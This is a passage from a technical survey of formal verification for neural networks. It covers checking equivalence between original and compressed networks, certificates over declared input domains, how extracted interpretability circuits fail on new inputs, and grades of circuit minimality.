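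The drawback is that the verifier overestimates how much the two halves can differ. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, f contains the neuron ReLU(x), and the matching neuron in g is ReLU(0.99x). Their true difference is between 0 and 0.01. Interval arithmetic gives the neurons ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.99, so it can only bound the difference between −0.99 and 1.

A better method writes each neuron's output in terms of x. It replaces ReLU(x) with 0.5x + 0.25, plus an error of up to 0.25 in either direction, and treats the other neuron the same way. When the verifier subtracts one output from the other, the terms in x nearly cancel. But the verifier treats the two errors as unrelated, so it has to allow for both being at their largest in opposite directions, and the range is still about −0.5 to 0.5. Each neuron whose input can be either negative or positive adds more error of this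 kind.

### Bounding the difference layer by layer

*Differential verification* tracks the difference between the networks from the start. Let h_f and h_g be the values that enter a layer in each network, and W_f and W_g the layer's weights. Leaving out the constants added in each layer,

W_f h_f − W_g h_g = W_f (h_f − h_g) + (W_f − W_g) h_g

At each layer, the new gap between the two networks is the old gap multiplied by f's weights, plus the effect of the difference in weights. The gap at the input is zero because both networks get the same x. If compression changed the weights only slightly, the gap starts small, but later layers can still magnify it.

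In the example, the gap before the ReLU is 0.01x, which is at most 0.01 in size. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the gap afterwards is also at most 0.01. That limit is about fifty times tighter than the one from the joined network.

Teuber and colleagues credit this approach to ReluDiff, a tool from 2020. Their own tool, VeryDiff, writes each value in f, each value in g and each gap as a linear function of the inputs plus bounded error terms, which is called a zonotope. Each neuron can be always on, always off or straddling zero, so a pair of matching neurons has nine possible combinations, six of which add no new error term to the gap. If the final limits are too loose, VeryDiff halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis on each half. The method is sound, but it may never reach an answer on some questions.

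### Why this doesn't help with Top-1 equivalence

Suppose a verifier proves that a class's lead in g is never more than 0.1 below its lead in f. If the lead in f is 0.01 on some input, the lead in g could be −0.09, and g would choose another class. Top-1 equivalence requires f and g to choose the same class even on such inputs. Near a tie, a bound on the difference therefore can't prove top-1 equivalence unless the verifier also shows that the lead of f's chosen class is never smaller in g. Teuber and colleagues argue that differential verification has this problem in general, whatever representation a tool uses.

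Turning on VeryDiff's gap tracking raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs from 106 to 484 on one set of pruned digit classifiers and from 23 to 352 on another. For Top-1 equivalence, it reduced the number slightly, from 1,433 to 1,401 and from 895 to 885, because VeryDiff spent time on limits it couldn't use.

δ-Top-1 equivalence leaves room for a gap. If δ is 0.9, the proof covers only inputs where f's chosen class leads by at least 2.2, and that class only has to stay ahead in g. Any reduction in the lead of less than 2.2 is harmless.

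δ-Top-1 equivalence is also a more realistic goal than Top-1 equivalence over large domains. Teuber and colleagues point out that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so Top-1 equivalence usually fails on large parts of the input space. However, a δ-Top-1 proof does not cover inputs where f's confidence is below δ, even if g is confidently wrong there. If f never reaches a confidence of δ anywhere in D, δ-Top-1 equivalence holds whatever g does.

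### How hard the problem is

For ReLU networks, checking ε-equivalence or Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete. Earlier work proved this for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for Top-1. A counterexample is a short, easily checked proof that two networks are not equivalent, but there may be no short proof that they are. As with ordinary verification, no known method is fast in the worst case.

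Checking Top-1 equivalence can't be easier than ordinary verification, as a small construction shows. Let v be a network whose output is positive exactly on the unsafe inputs. Let f score A at 0 and B at −1 on every input, and let g score A at 0 and B at v(x). Then f always picks A, while g picks B exactly when x is unsafe. The two networks make the same choice on every input exactly when no input is unsafe, so a fast test for Top-1 equivalence would also be a fast test for safety.

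Teuber and colleagues prove that δ-Top-1 equivalence is coNP-hard, so it is at least as hard as the other two. They don't show that it is in coNP, because their argument for Top-1 handles only linear constraints and softmax uses exponentials.

These results apply to worst-case pairs of networks. A compressed network's weights are usually close to the original's, and differential verification takes advantage of that.

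### What VeryDiff could prove

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with several other tools, including α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier that they ran on joined networks. Each median speedup below covers only the questions that both VeryDiff and the tool it was compared with settled.

| Test | Questions | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
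| Aircraft collision avoidance, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle classification, δ-Top-1 | 1,600 | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The aircraft networks have five inputs, and pruning had removed 5% to 30% of their neurons. VeryDiff settled nearly every question about them, with 150 proofs and 153 counterexamples. The digit classifier has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and pruning had removed 5% of them. VeryDiff's speedup on the classifier is probably exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN was set to spend 80% of its time on this test tightening limits on individual neurons. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples for the classifier, 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

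The particle classifiers are small networks for sorting collisions at CERN. Developers would like to prune them because decisions there have to be very fast. Each has five classes and two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons. Teuber and colleagues pruned and retrained them, then tested values of δ from 0.5 to 0.9999999. VeryDiff found a counterexample in 1,427 of the 1,600 questions. Some of the pruned networks performed badly, including one whose accuracy fell from 75% to 37%.

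Tracking the gap helped most at moderate values of δ. For one network with two layers of 20 neurons, VeryDiff proved 0.9-Top-1 equivalence in 300 seconds. With gap tracking off, it had covered only 19% of the domain when it timed out after ten minutes. As δ approaches 1, the advantage disappears and the guarantee loses most of its value. For three networks, α,β-CROWN matched VeryDiff's best result, but in each case that result applied only where the original network was at least 99.99999% confident.

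VeryDiff replaces the confidence condition with a condition on how far the top class's score leads each of the other scores. This is exact for two classes but looser for more. With five classes and δ = 0.9, it also includes inputs where f's confidence is as low as 0.69. An apparent counterexample may therefore be an input that the claim doesn't cover. This happened at first in 62 of the questions about particle classifiers, and VeryDiff later found a genuine counterexample in 52 of them.

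The speedups also shrank as the weights moved further apart and when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two. The tests used only plain ReLU networks, and the methods would need substantial extension before they could compare two transformers, such as neighbouring links in Somani's chain.

### One-way implication

A company that puts a smaller network into a medical device may only need it to be right whenever the original is, not to match the original exactly. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, study this relation on small neighbourhoods around individual images, brain recordings and heart recordings. The relation can hold even if neither network is robust. It depends on knowing the right answer, which they assume is the same throughout each neighbourhood.

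Their check requires more than implication. If c is the correct class, then for every input in the neighbourhood and every other class j, it requires

g_c(x) − g_j(x) ≥ f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The check passes if the correct class c has at least as large a margin over every other class in g as in f. If it passes and f is right, then g is right too. But the check can fail even when both networks are right, for example when c leads by 5 in f and by 3 in g. Baninajjar and colleagues note that a modified version could test only whether g is right whenever f is.

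One experiment compared an ordinary classifier with two trained to resist attacks. At the smallest perturbation, all three were provably correct throughout every neighbourhood, so the correctness of any one implied the correctness of the others in every case. The check proved this in 0% to 57% of cases, depending on the pair and the direction. A low percentage therefore doesn't mean that one network makes mistakes the other avoids.

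The check also depends on the scale of the scores. If f is always right and g multiplies f's scores by ten, the check succeeds from f to g and fails from g to f, although both networks make the same decisions. On the image tests, Baninajjar and colleagues found that *distilled* networks, which developers train to imitate a larger network, did better on this check than pruned or quantized ones. Their advantage may come largely from bigger scores, since on handwritten digits the correct class's lead was on average at least 18 points larger in the distilled networks than in the originals.

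Their comparison of joint and separate analysis gives clearer evidence. Joint analysis puts both networks into one optimization problem with a shared input, much like a joined network. For quantized digit classifiers, this narrowed the average range for the difference in leads from 1.002 under separate analysis to 0.013. For distilled networks, whose weights needn't resemble the original's, the range shrank by only about a third.

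### Certificates that cover most inputs

Each relation described so far fails if even one input violates it. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, argue that this is too strict for many uses. One compressed network might differ noticeably from the original on 0.5% of inputs and another on 10%. Both fail an ε-equivalence check, so an engineer can't use it to tell them apart.

Their alternative requires closeness on only a share γ of the domain. It holds if D has a subset S such that

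- S makes up at least a share γ of D's volume, and
- for every x in S, f(x) and g(x) differ by at most ε.

If γ is 99.99%, SimCert proves that the two networks' outputs differ by more than ε on at most 0.01% of the domain's volume. Li, Song and Li call γ a confidence level, but it isn't the chance that the certificate is right, and it has nothing to do with softmax. SimCert uses no random samples, unlike randomized smoothing, whose certificates can be wrong because they rely on them.

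The certificate doesn't identify S, so a user can't tell from it whether any particular input is safe. It also measures volume, treating every point in the domain as equally likely and every input coordinate as independent. Real images aren't distributed that way. If 30 pixel values can each vary over some range, the inputs where all 30 are in the lower 70% of their ranges make up 0.7³⁰ of the volume, or about 0.002%. A 99.99% certificate would still hold if the two networks differed on all of them. If dark images like these are common in practice, users could run into the exceptions often.

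To compute a certificate, SimCert first uses differential verification to find two linear functions of the input that enclose the gap between f and g. If pruning removed a neuron, SimCert puts a dummy neuron with an output of zero in its place, so that the layers still line up. It then treats the input as random and limits how often the linear functions can exceed ε, using Bernstein's inequality:

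P(Z − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Z is the value of a linear function, σ² is its variance and M is the most it can differ from its mean. An earlier method, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the inputs but not the variance. The gap between a network and its compressed version usually varies little, so including the variance tends to give a tighter bound.

Both inequalities can be very loose. In an example from Li, Song and Li, x is between −1 and 1, the gap lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality certifies 13.9% of the inputs and Bernstein's certifies 23.6%. But the two bounding functions alone prove closeness on about 78% of the inputs, because the upper one never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56. The exact share is easy to compute with one input variable but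 much harder with many, which is when the inequalities become useful.

The main test on pruned networks used an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and let 30 input values vary. Li, Song and Li pruned between 1% and 15% of the network, allowing a larger ε for heavier pruning, and looked for the largest range of variation they could certify. With γ at 99.99%, that range was 9% to 20% larger than the range NeuroDiff, a successor to ReluDiff, could certify for every input. The gain is modest for giving up a guarantee about every input, so someone who can accept the smaller range is probably better off with the full proof.

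## The declared domain and what lies outside it

A guarantee covers only the inputs in its declared domain, so leaving out the domain changes the claim. "The circuit closes quotations correctly" is a claim about every possible prompt. Somani proved it for 1,280 listed prompts, but a solver found an input outside the list where it fails, so the general claim is false even though the proof is sound.

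### Four kinds of domain

| Domain | What it covers | How to check a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | Those prompts and no others | Look for it in the list |
| Ball around a data point | Every input within a set distance of that point | Measure the distance |
| Region of input space | Every input within stated limits | Compare each number with its limits |
| Bounded set of abstract inputs | Every short sequence of a few symbols | Translate the input into symbols, then check the sequence |

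The guarantee covers only the exact prompts on the list, so it doesn't cover a prompt with one extra space. Somani recorded hashes of the prompts and of the tokenizer's vocabulary, which lets others confirm that they have the same list and that the text splits into the same tokens.

A ball can be tiny even though it contains infinitely many inputs. Hadad and colleagues' main test on handwritten digits allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels. The ball covers at most 2% of each pixel's range, and an image has 784 pixels, so the ball fills at most 0.02⁷⁸⁴ of the space of possible images, or about 10⁻¹³³². A ball around one person's handwritten 7 will almost certainly exclude another person's 7. Checking whether an image is in the ball requires the image at its centre, which users of a model may not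 have.

Regions work best when each input number has a physical meaning. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) studies box-shaped regions, which set a lower and an upper limit for each number. One of the paper's networks balances a pole on a moving cart, and its region includes only states where the pole's angular velocity is between −2 and 0, which a controller can check from a sensor reading. Limits on individual pixels can't pick out "photographs of stop signs in the rain". Marzari and colleagues left image datasets out of their tests partly because pixels lack this kind of physical meaning.

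Some results concern abstract inputs, such as the sequence [2, 0, 2] that refuted the proposed program in Somani's surrogate test. Applying such a result to real text requires translating the text into symbols, and the proof doesn't cover that step. For example, if the translation replaced every ordinary word with the same symbol, two sentences with different words could become the same sequence. The result would then apply to both only if the network also treated them alike.

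### Combining results from different domains

An argument that depends on several proofs, such as one that transfers a guarantee to the original model, holds only where the proofs' domains overlap. Suppose one proof shows that a surrogate matches a circuit on all sequences of up to five symbols, and another shows that a program matches the surrogate on all sequences of up to eight. Together, they establish a match between the program and the circuit only for sequences of up to five symbols. If the proofs instead covered two lists with no prompts in common, they would not establish that the program matches the circuit on any prompt, even if both proofs were correct.

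If a property is proved on each of two domains, it holds on every input in either one. This doesn't always extend to properties that compare inputs, such as invariance. For example, a circuit could answer "single" to every English prompt on one list and "double" to every French prompt on another. Its answer would then be invariant within each list but not across both.

Extending a domain is harder than combining domains because it requires evidence about inputs that no proof has covered. Three groups of experiments suggest that agreement inside a domain is often a poor predictor of behavior outside it.

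### Circuits that failed on fresh prompts

Somani tested whether circuits extracted from the normalization-free GPT-2-scale model still gave correct answers on prompts that weren't used to choose them. The pilot was defective because its dataset appeared to have 128 prompts but contained only 16 templates, each repeated eight times. A perfect score therefore amounted to at most 16 out of 16. Somani kept the records but doesn't count them as evidence of generalization.

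In each of the three later rounds, Somani used a development set to choose a circuit and fresh prompts to test it once. Somani then added those prompts to the next round's development set and never used them for testing again.

| Round | Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Quotation circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
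| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

Testing several circuits on the same test set would make it much more likely that one passes by chance. Suppose a researcher has ten candidate circuits, each wrong on 1% of prompts. Each has about an 8% chance of getting all 256 prompts in a fresh test set right. If the researcher tries all ten on the same set, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%, assuming their errors are independent. The researcher could then report a perfect score for a circuit that is no better than the others.

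The bracket circuits in rounds A and B were exact on their development prompts, and their failures on fresh prompts were close to the boundary between the two answers. Before round C, Somani therefore committed to a new rule that favoured the circuit with the largest minimum margin and considered the number of edges only after that.

The new rule did not produce a circuit that was both small and always right. The quotation circuit had only 17 edges but missed one prompt. The bracket circuit kept all 144 attention heads and had 340 edges. Somani points out that both tasks require the same steps, finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference in size probably reflects how this model learned them.

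The quotation circuits' perfect scores in rounds A and B are weaker evidence than they look. A circuit that is wrong on one prompt in 512 would still pass a test of 256 prompts about 61% of the time. The fresh prompts also covered the same two tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure failure on more unusual text.

Somani then changed the goal from finding a circuit that generalizes to building one that is exact on a fixed list. The list has 1,280 prompts, made up of round C's 768 development prompts and its 512 fresh ones. Somani used this same list to choose the programs, calibrate the readouts, extract the final circuit and verify it. This left no fresh prompts, and Somani does not claim that the final circuit works on prompts outside the list.

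The known counterexample outside the list is a synthetic input from an earlier setup that limited sequences to a length of three. The proof never covered this input, so the failure doesn't contradict it. The failure does show that the circuit is not correct on all inputs, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common failures are. The sequence [2, 0, 2], by contrast, lies inside the domain proposed for the surrogate's program.

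### Circuits that failed close to their samples

Circuits can also fail on inputs almost identical to those used to select them. Hadad and colleagues extracted circuits from four small image networks. Three classify photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value from a picture of a runway.

For each batch of three images, both methods started with the full network and tried deleting its parts one at a time. The sampling method accepted a deletion if the remaining circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the network's on those three images. The certified method accepted it only if a verifier, run on the circuit and the network joined together, proved that the tolerance held throughout the balls around the images. For the classifiers, the output was the score of the correct class.

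| Dataset | Parts in the network | Average kept by sampling | Average kept by certified method | Sampled circuits within tolerance throughout the balls | Average time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

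All the certified circuits stayed within tolerance, as the method guarantees. The more informative result is that they needed only about one to three extra parts on average. The main drawback was that certification took longer than sampling, which took less than a third of a second per circuit. Hadad and colleagues gave the verifier 45 seconds of search per question and excluded the 1% to 5% of batches where it couldn't determine whether the sampled circuit was faithful.

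The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling because the sampling method checked only the three original images. A method that also tried random changes or deliberate attacks would probably have done better. A circuit can also exceed the tolerance without giving a different answer. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tried another criterion, requiring the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. By that criterion, 73% of the sampled circuits were faithful throughout the balls, compared with 19.2% under the main one.

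Both methods gave worse results on larger balls. On MNIST, the share of sampled circuits that stayed within tolerance fell from 46% at a radius of 0.005 to zero at 0.05. The certified circuits still passed at 0.05, but they had grown to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. On TaxiNet at a radius of 0.01, the certified circuits kept 7.9 of 8 filters. As with Somani's bracket circuit, a wider domain can force the method to keep almost the whole network.

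### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested larger changes to the input in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening ones. The team then simplified the second attention layer and compared the simplified models with the originals.

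One simplification compressed the query and key vectors, which have 32 numbers each, by projecting them onto a few main directions. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, a version with eight directions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

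The compressed vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details. The coarse information was enough for familiar sequences, so anyone who studied only those would have concluded that the simplified model accurately described the original.

Another simplification made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on unfamiliar structures but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A simplified model can therefore overestimate the original's performance as well as underestimate it. Overestimating is more dangerous in a safety check, because the simplified model could pass every test on inputs where the original fails.

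Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java, and the simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was larger for tasks that require precise copying, such as repeating a name used earlier. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, possibly because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time.

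More recent experiments on circuits, rather than compressed attention, have found related failures in larger models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They extracted a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested it on related variants. In these tests, a score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's average preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every part ablated.

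Each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. One task was to identify the contents of a particular box from a list of objects in boxes. A circuit extracted from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some of the failures may be small. In all nine pairs for a sequence-copying task, both circuits passed.

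The scores are averages, and Makou and colleagues warn that an average can hide failures on individual inputs.

### Stability when the examples change

A researcher might try to fix this by making the extracted circuit depend less on the examples chosen. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Circuits* with a form of randomized smoothing. They randomly delete examples from the dataset, run an existing extraction method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. With their main image settings, each example has a 60% chance of deletion, and a component enters the circuit only if it provably appears in more than 95% of such runs. They prove, with 99.9% confidence for each component, that adding, removing or replacing one example would not change its place in the circuit.

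The domain of this guarantee is a set of datasets, not a set of inputs to the network. The guarantee establishes that the same procedure would select the same components if run on a slightly different dataset. It doesn't establish what the circuit outputs on a new image, or whether that output matches the original model's.

Anani and colleagues measured how the circuits performed on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-A, a difficult collection, the certified circuits had an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. The 94% is also poor evidence that the circuits are faithful to the original. The full network is right on only 7% of the images, so a circuit that is right on 94% must disagree with it on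 most of them.

### When agreement does extend

Agreement can carry over to new inputs under some conditions. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves one such result for functions that depend on only a few input features. If the true function and a learned function are both of this kind and agree on enough training samples, the learned function will very probably have a low error rate on a new distribution, provided that the features the two functions use are distributed as before. The other features can change in any way.

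Suppose a network and its simplified version both choose a closing quotation mark by looking only at the type of the last opening mark. If they rarely disagree on news articles, they will also rarely disagree on recipes with the same mix of opening marks. The bracket experiments did not meet this condition, because the models relied on nesting depth and the test changed the depth. For most trained networks, nobody knows exactly which features matter, so the condition is hard to check before using the result.

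### Proofs about a domain and statistics about a distribution

A proof about a bounded domain rules out exceptions inside it. A statistical claim allows some exceptions and has a stated chance of being wrong, but it can cover a distribution of inputs that is too large or complicated for a proof.

Marzari and colleagues use a standard formula for such claims. Suppose that less than a fraction R of a region has some property. The chance that n independent random points from the region all have it is then less than Rⁿ. If all n points do have the property, and Rⁿ is at most δ, it follows with confidence 1 − δ that at least a fraction R of the region has it. Solving for n gives

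n ≥ ln δ / ln R

For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a region has the property, 1,379 successful samples are enough, regardless of the network's size or number of inputs. But a proof can establish that the property holds for 100% of a continuous region (R = 1), which no finite number of samples can do.

Marzari and colleagues compared the two approaches on collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. The task was to find the region of inputs where a network gives particular advice, which means computing the domain instead of choosing it in advance.

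| Method | Time | Share of the true region found | Share of the result that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 6,352 seconds | 100% | 0% |
| Sound approximation | 12.8 seconds | 90.8% | 0% |
| Random sampling with statistical checks | 0.3 seconds | 90.5% | 0.06% |

On a harder flight-control task with a target of 90%, the sound method found only 78.7% of the region in 656 seconds. The sampling method found 90.1% in 66 seconds, with an error of 0.3%. Accepting that error for more speed and coverage may make sense for a developer looking for weak spots in a controller, but it makes less sense if an attacker can choose the inputs, because they can search for the exceptions and use only those.

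The formula also requires fresh random samples from the distribution that the claim is about. If a finished circuit answered 1,280 such prompts correctly, its error rate would be below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. Somani's result doesn't support that estimate, because the circuit was built using the same 1,280 prompts. On those prompts, the proof is stronger than a statistical claim, but it provides no error rate for any other input.

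### Is a guarantee over a finite domain useless?

One objection to a finite domain is that users will type prompts outside it. Somani replies that the result is a precise certificate for one artefact and one domain. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the certificate useful to someone who writes a prompt outside that domain.

The objection is much weaker when the domain contains every input the system can receive. For example, the accuracy proofs for small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers cover every possible input. The domain for a controller that takes a few sensor readings may also include nearly every input, if the sensors have known ranges.

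Software can also enforce a domain by checking each input and sending any that fall outside it to a fallback, such as a human operator or a simpler controller. How well this works depends on how often the fallback takes over. A pole-balancing controller might rarely leave its certified region, but almost every real prompt would fall outside a domain of 1,280 listed prompts.

Searching a small domain with a solver is often enough to show that a general explanation is wrong. If someone claims that a program describes a circuit on all inputs, a single counterexample such as [2, 0, 2] refutes the claim. A proof that the program matches the circuit on that small domain would not confirm the claim, because the two could still differ on other inputs.

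A finite set of checks can sometimes cover many more inputs than it lists. If the program head in Somani's final circuit always selects a single position, the circuit's answer depends only on that position and the token there, because the MLP layer before the head processes each token separately. With two quotation marks and 1,024 positions, about two thousand checks could cover prompts with any wording, as long as the head's rule selects the right mark. Somani's verifier instead repeats the calculation for each full prompt, so new prompts need new certificates.

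## Necessity and minimality claims

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, meaning roughly that it has no unnecessary parts. Even for the same network, whether this is true depends on the declared domain, what counts as a working circuit, what replaces the parts left out, and which parts the researcher counts.

The domain has a clear effect in a related problem, deciding which inputs a system can do without. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied a digit classifier that reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but the minimum is fifteen on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of values. For each of the four extra blocks, there are two inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions.

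A looser standard for a working circuit also allows smaller circuits. Hadad and colleagues write the standard as a test, Φ(C, G), which is true if circuit C is close enough to the full network G. When they raised the allowed difference in the correct class's score from 0.5 to 3 on their digit classifier, the average certified circuit shrank from 22 neurons to about 12.

In another experiment, the missing neurons could take any values they take on images near the one being tested. The certified circuits averaged 11 neurons when each pixel could differ from that image by at most 0.005, and 23 neurons when it could differ by at most 0.05.

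The size of a circuit depends on the graph, which lists the parts and the connections between them. Somani's circuit has only three edges because the graph treats a whole MLP layer as one part. That layer has 3,072 hidden neurons in a standard GPT-2 of this size, so the same circuit would have thousands of edges in a graph of individual neurons, and some of them might be removable.

### Four grades of minimality

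Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality, from weakest to strongest. In each case, C is a circuit that passes the test.

| Grade | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose deletion makes C fail |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single part makes C fail |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any part or combination of parts makes C fail |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit in the graph with fewer parts passes |

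The weakest grade of minimality comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). That paper uses "minimal" for subset-minimal circuits and "minimum" for cardinally minimal ones, so the same word can mean different things in different papers.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network of six components that reads two bits, x₁ and x₂. It uses XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components are

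v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network outputs v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, which leaves x₂. A circuit passes the test if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs when the deleted components are set to 0.

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes, because x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂. Deleting v₁ leaves 0, and deleting either v₂ or v₃ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂, so deleting any one component breaks the circuit. But deleting v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which equals x₂ and still passes. The circuit is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal. Someone who tried deleting only one component at a time would wrongly conclude that the task needs all three.

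The circuit {v₂, v₄} also passes, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither component passes alone, so this circuit is subset-minimal. It isn't cardinally minimal, because {v₁} passes with only one component.

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because deleting v₁ breaks it but deleting v₆ changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because deleting any one of its components changes the output.

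### Searching for minimal circuits

In the image experiments described earlier, Hadad and colleagues used a greedy search that tries deleting each part once. A later deletion can make an earlier part removable, so a more thorough version repeats the pass until no remaining part can be deleted.

Binary search is much faster because it deletes parts in blocks. It deletes the first half of the list, then tries a longer block if the remaining circuit passes or a shorter one if it fails. It ends with a circuit that passes and one part whose deletion would make that circuit fail.

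| Search | What it reaches | Most checks for n parts | Most checks for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | A quasi-minimal circuit | About log₂ n | 10 |
| One greedy pass | A quasi-minimal circuit at some point along the way | n | 1,000 |
| Repeated greedy passes | A locally minimal circuit | n(n + 1)/2 | 500,500 |

The number of checks matters because each one may be a hard verification problem. At 45 seconds per check, ten checks take less than eight minutes, while 500,500 take about 260 days.

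A stronger guarantee doesn't always produce a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, greedy search deletes v₆ and then stops at five components, even if the pass is repeated, because every other single deletion changes the output. Binary search from v₆ down to v₁ first deletes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, which preserves the output because v₄ and v₅ cancel out. It stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃} after two checks, but in the opposite order it returns the whole network.

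The gap can be much larger. In one of Hadad and colleagues' proofs, a network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs the sum of one neuron with value x and any number of pairs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Each pair sums to zero, but deleting only one of its two neurons changes the output. With 100 pairs, greedy search keeps all 201 neurons, although one is enough.

### When greedy search works better

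These failures all involve parts that cancel each other. They can't happen if the test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The XOR test is not monotonic, because {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails.

With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search returns C, but a smaller circuit B inside C also passes. Some part of C is then not in B. When the search tried deleting that part, the remaining circuit still contained all of B, so by monotonicity it would have passed, and the search would have deleted the part. But the part is still in C, so no such B can exist.

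Tests that set missing parts to zero are not monotonic in general, because a restored part may work against the right answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that a different kind of test can be monotonic. This test requires the circuit to stay within tolerance on every input in a set Z, for every combination of values that the missing parts take on some input in a set Z′ that contains Z.

Adding a part to the circuit replaces that part's range of possible values with the value it takes on the current input. That value was already in the range, so the larger circuit has fewer cases to handle.

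The proof also requires that if some parts take certain values on one input in Z′ and the other parts take certain values on another, a single input in Z′ produces both sets of values. This is a strong requirement. For example, two neurons that always have equal values can't be at 0.2 and 0.8 at the same time, even if each value is possible separately. Neurons in trained networks are often correlated, so the condition probably fails in many of them. Greedy search may still find a good circuit in those networks, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the circuit is subset-minimal.

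### Lower limits on circuit size

A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than necessary, as {v₂, v₄} is. Checking every smaller circuit is usually impossible, since a network with 31 parts has about two billion circuits. Hadad and colleagues instead look for *blocking sets*, groups of parts from which every passing circuit must contain at least one.

If the test is monotonic, a group is a blocking set exactly when deleting the whole group from the full network makes the network fail the test. Suppose a network has parts a, b, c, d and e, and a researcher finds that it fails when a is deleted, when b and c are deleted together, and when c and d are deleted together. Every passing circuit must then contain a, at least one of b and c, and at least one of c and d. The smallest set that meets these conditions is {a, c}, so no passing circuit has fewer than two parts.

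If {a, c} passes the test, it is cardinally minimal. If it fails, the network fails without b, d and e, so {b, d, e} is another blocking set. The smallest set that overlaps all four blocking sets then has three parts, so the lower limit rises to three.

A *hitting set* is a set that overlaps every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that, if the test is monotonic, the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a cardinally minimal circuit. An incomplete list of blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the size of that circuit. Finding the smallest hitting set is another NP-complete problem, but current solvers often handle it well in practice.

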